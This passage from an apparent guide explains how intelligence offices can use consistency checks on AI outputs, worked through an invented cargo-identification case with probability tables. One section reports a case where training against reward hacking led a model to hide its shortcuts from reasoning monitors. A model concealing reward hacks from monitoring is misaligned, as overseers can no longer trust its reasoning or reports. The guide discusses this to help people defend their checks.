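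Because the second model disagreed, the analyst returns to the documents. When the analyst blacks out item 14's trade name and asks the first model again, the model answers "water pump" in 15 of 20 runs, so its earlier identification had depended on that name. The manufacturer's catalogue lists both a centrifuge part and a pump under the name, and the recorded weight would fit either one large pump or a crate of small parts. After reading everything, the analyst puts the probability of a centrifuge part at 40%.

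Whether 40% is enough to justify boarding depends on what the commander has to gain and lose. Let p be the probability that item 14 is a centrifuge part, V the value of recovering one, and B the cost of boarding a ship that is carrying a pump. Boarding raises the chance of recovery from 40% to 90%, so it is worthwhile if

p × 0.5 × V > (1 − p) × B

If the commander thinks that V is twice B, the navy should board when p is above 50%. All the estimates in the opinion swap were above 50%, and so was the 72%, so neither of those flags would have changed the decision. The second model's flag did change it, because following it up brought the estimate down to 40%. When time is short, the office should start with the flags that could move an estimate across the threshold.

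The checks can't determine how high the probability must be before a commander should board. A commander who thinks V is four times B should board at any probability above 33%, and so should still board at 40%.

### How often a flag is right

Suppose that 10 of every 100 assessments are wrong, and that a check catches 80% of errors and wrongly flags 20% of sound assessments. The check flags 8 of the 10 wrong assessments and 18 of the 90 sound ones. Of the 26 flagged assessments, 8 are wrong (31%), and 2 errors remain among the 74 unflagged assessments (2.7%).

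Flagged assessments are therefore three times as likely to be wrong, but most are still sound. They need a closer look, and rejecting them automatically would usually be a mistake.

The result depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of assessments that are wrong before anyone runs a check:

| Wrong assessments per 100 | Flags | Share of flags that are right | Share of unflagged assessments that are wrong |
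|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21 | 8% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 26 | 31% | 2.7% |
| 40 | 44 | 73% | 14% |

An office that doesn't know its base rate can estimate it from the share of assessments the check flags. If that share is f, the base rate is (f − 0.20)/(0.80 − 0.20), so 26 flags in 100 assessments imply a base rate of 10%. But the estimate is very rough. With only 100 assessments, the 95% confidence interval runs from zero to about 24%, even if the office knows exactly how well the check works.

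Changing the threshold trades missed errors against wasted reviews. These invented figures again assume 10 errors in 100 assessments:

| Threshold | Errors caught | Sound assessments flagged | Flags per 100 | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 50% | 5% | 9.5 | 5 |
| Middle | 80% | 20% | 26 | 2 |
| Strict | 90% | 40% | 45 | 1 |

Moving from the lenient threshold to the middle one takes about 5.5 extra reviews for each extra error caught, and moving from the middle one to the strict one takes 19. Those 19 reviews are worth doing if the error could lead to an armed boarding, but are probably too many for a routine summary of shipping news, so the office should set different thresholds for different kinds of work.

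False alarms add up across checks, as they do across wordings. If eight independent checks each wrongly flag 20% of sound assessments, 83% of sound assessments get at least one flag. To keep the total at 20%, each check could flag only about 2.8% of sound assessments, so each would also catch fewer errors.

### Passes that share a cause

The figure of 2 missed errors assumes that the check catches every kind of error equally well. Suppose instead that half of the 10 errors stay the same between runs, and that the check flags these no more often than it flags sound answers. It then catches 4 of the 5 errors that vary but only 1 of the 5 that don't. That leaves 5 errors among the 77 unflagged assessments, or 6.5%.

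It's tempting to fix this by adding checks. If each check caught 80% of all errors independently, every pass would divide the odds of an error by four. But if all the checks are blind to self-consistent errors, extra passes soon stop helping:

| Checks passed | Chance of error if the checks are independent | If half the errors are self-consistent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 6.5% |
| 2 | 0.7% | 5.6% |
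| 3 | 0.2% | 5.3% |
| 10 | 0.00001% | 5.3% |

The last column levels off at about 5.3% (5 in 95) because these checks can't distinguish the 5 self-consistent errors from the 90 sound answers. Adding a different kind of check helps much more. For an assessment that has passed three of these checks, the chance of an error falls to about 2.7% if it also passes one that catches 60% of self-consistent errors and has the same 20% rate of false flags.

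Before counting two passed checks as separate evidence, the office should name a plausible mistake and consider whether both checks would miss it. For item 14, the obvious one is being misled by a trade name. Repeating the question and rewording it would both miss that mistake, so their 59 matching answers count as one piece of evidence about the identification. The second model worked from other documents, so it could expose the mistake.

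The same caution applies to flags. Stated confidence and reported belief come from the same 20 runs, so if both had raised a flag, the office would have had only one reason for concern.

### Measuring a check on known answers

The 80% and 20% have to come from somewhere. An office can measure its own rates by running the whole procedure on a known-answer set. Suppose it uses 60 old manifests for ships that inspectors later searched, and gets these invented results:

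| Model's answer | At least one flag | No flags | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| Right | 9 | 39 | 48 |

The procedure caught 8 of 12 errors (67%) and wrongly flagged 9 of 48 right answers (19%). Testing the checks together removes the need to guess how much they overlap, because the table already includes the effect of any shared cause.

The numbers are less precise than they look, with 95% confidence intervals of about 35% to 90% for the catch rate and 9% to 33% for the rate of false flags. Measuring a catch rate of 80% to within 10 percentage points takes about 60 wrong answers, which means about 300 manifests if the model gets one in five wrong.

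Declassified cases are the most realistic source. The office can screen out cases the model memorized in training by asking it for each outcome without giving it the file, and dropping any case it gets right. The remaining cases are still an unusual sample, because agencies don't declassify cases at random.

Resolved forecasts are easier to collect and score. An office can use only events that took place after the model's training data ended, and the model must not be able to search for the outcome. But a new set will contain mostly short-term forecasts, because questions about the next three years can take that long to resolve.

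The office can also invent manifests and slip them into the ordinary queue, so that it knows their contents in advance. This tests the staff as well as the model, since somebody still has to respond to the flag. The office can also include misleading trade names on purpose, although the tester then chooses the mixture of errors, which may not match real work. Someone must be responsible for removing every planted ship before its report reaches a commander.

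A set of easy questions can make a check look better than it is. Suppose the check catches 80% of errors that vary and 20% of self-consistent ones. If one error in five is self-consistent in the known-answer set, the overall catch rate is 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 20% = 68%. If three in five are self-consistent in real work, the rate drops to 44%. Right answers to easy questions also tend to be stable, so the check may wrongly flag more right answers to hard questions.

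Older questions may also be out of date, because smugglers change their methods. Manifests from 2015 may contain none of the trade names that cause trouble now. The measured rates apply to only one version of the model, so the office has to measure them again after an update.

DefenseScoop (2024) reported that the Pentagon had given Scale AI a one-year contract to create evaluation sets for military support tasks, such as organising the findings of after-action reports. Fox's *DoD to develop scalable genAI testing datasets* describes another Pentagon programme, in which more than 200 clinicians and healthcare analysts compared three language models for use in military medicine. Test sets like these measure how well a model does a task. To measure how well a consistency check detects errors, an office would also have to run the check on the test sets and compare the answers it flags with the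 model's errors.

### When a check becomes a training target

A check can stop working if developers train a model to pass it. Training rewards any behavior that passes the check, so the model can learn to repeat its mistakes more reliably instead of becoming more accurate.

In the earlier example, 10 of the 100 assessments are wrong, and 5 of those errors are self-consistent. The check flags 5 of the errors and 18 sound answers. Suppose a developer then trains the model to give the same answer to every wording, which makes 4 of the other 5 errors self-consistent. The model still makes 10 errors, but the check now catches only 2.6 of them on average. The total number of flags falls from 23 to about 21, which the office could easily mistake for an improvement.

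Google observed a similar effect in a model's written reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run that penalized reward hacks, which are shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task as intended. The penalty accidentally applied to the reasoning too, and the share of reward hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

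According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of hacking in its solutions became 26% more frequent. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The number that the model discussed would have fallen from about 89 to 80, so anyone who monitored only the reasoning would have seen a small improvement. But the number it took without discussing them would have risen from 11 to 46.

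In a comparable run without the penalty on its reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. But the penalty was tested in one small run that Google didn't use for any production model, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere. Although that run concerned written reasoning rather than the consistency of answers, in both cases training can remove the sign of a fault without fixing the fault.

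An office can protect its checks by withholding some wordings and known-answer questions from the model's developer and replacing them regularly. It can also ask the developer whether training rewarded consistency. After each update, it should compare the number of flags with the number of errors on fresh known-answer questions. If flags become rarer but errors don't, the check has become less useful.

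Staff can make a check less useful in the same way. If an office rewards analysts for reports without flags, some will adjust their prompts until the flags disappear.

### What official guidance requires

The two main US policy documents on AI in intelligence and national security don't require any of these consistency checks.

ODNI's directive *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* (2025) requires each intelligence agency to audit its AI periodically and to test it for unexpected changes in performance, either continuously or at intervals the agency chooses. Staff remain responsible for analysis that draws on AI, and they must be able to challenge and reject the AI's findings. Consistency checks could help with all of this, but an agency could comply without them. Most of the directive doesn't apply to free public AI that an agency uses unmodified and on the same terms as everyone else.

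ICD 505 bases its rules for managing risk on a 2024 memorandum, NSM-25, which the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinded in June. The new memorandum requires AI for national security to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines robustness as maintaining performance in a variety of circumstances, and rewording a question would be a natural way to test that. It also gave defence and intelligence leaders 120 days, until autumn 2026, to submit standardised testing methods for review. The methods may be classified, so outsiders may never learn whether they include consistency checks.

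The privacy group EPIC objects that NSM-25 came with a framework of minimum risk-management practices and that its replacement has none. According to an analysis from the Council on Foreign Relations, the new policy moves testing inside the government and makes assurance a contract term. An office that wants consistency checks could therefore require them in its contracts, as long as it keeps the test questions to itself.

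CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information centre, lists difficulties of testing AI in a presentation about the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025). They include outputs that are rarely repeatable and that can change when the input changes slightly. Testers can measure the first problem by repeating a question and the second by rewording it.

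A congressional watchdog reported in October that some military AI projects don't closely follow the Pentagon's own guidelines for responsible AI (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*). That same month, the Pentagon told its buyers how to carry out presidential directives on "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral AI (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). A buyer who wants evidence that a model is "truth-seeking" could start with an opinion-swap test.

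### Wording the report

A report should give the finding, the results that bear on it and the kind of error the checks would miss. Under ICD 505, agencies must tell recipients when AI produced or substantially influenced the data, unless security or operational reasons prevent it. Federal News Network reports that a separate ODNI standard covers how analysts cite open sources, including services that use AI.

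If the identification fails, the office might write:

> We cannot identify item 14. An AI model called it a centrifuge part in 11 of 20 attempts and a water pump in the other 9, so at least 9 of the 20 answers are wrong. We found no other source that identifies it. We recommend obtaining the port's weighing record before deciding whether to board.

If it passes every check:

> Item 14 is likely a centrifuge part. We have low confidence in this judgement because it rests on an AI model's reading of one line in the manifest. The model gave the same answer in all 60 attempts, and its estimate did not depend on the user's opinion. These tests cannot rule out a mistake that the model makes every time. In a trial on 60 old manifests, 4 of the 43 answers that passed these tests were wrong.

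The last two sentences stop a reader from taking "60 of 60" as the probability that the answer is right.

For the mixed result in the invented case:

> Item 14 is unlikely to be a centrifuge part, but we cannot rule it out. We have low confidence in this judgement because the documents fit more than one product. One AI model called the item a centrifuge part in 59 of 60 attempts. However, the manufacturer uses the same trade name for centrifuge parts and water pumps, and when we removed that name, the model usually called the item a water pump. A second model, working from the weighing record and photographs, called it a water pump in 14 of 20 attempts. We recommend waiting for the refuelling stop. If the ship passes the friendly port without stopping, the commander should reconsider boarding.

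The office should avoid phrases such as "verified by AI" and "passed five of eight checks". A commander could interpret "five of eight" as a 63% chance that the item is a centrifuge part, or assume the five passes outweigh the three flags. In this case, the second model's flag mattered more than all five passes.
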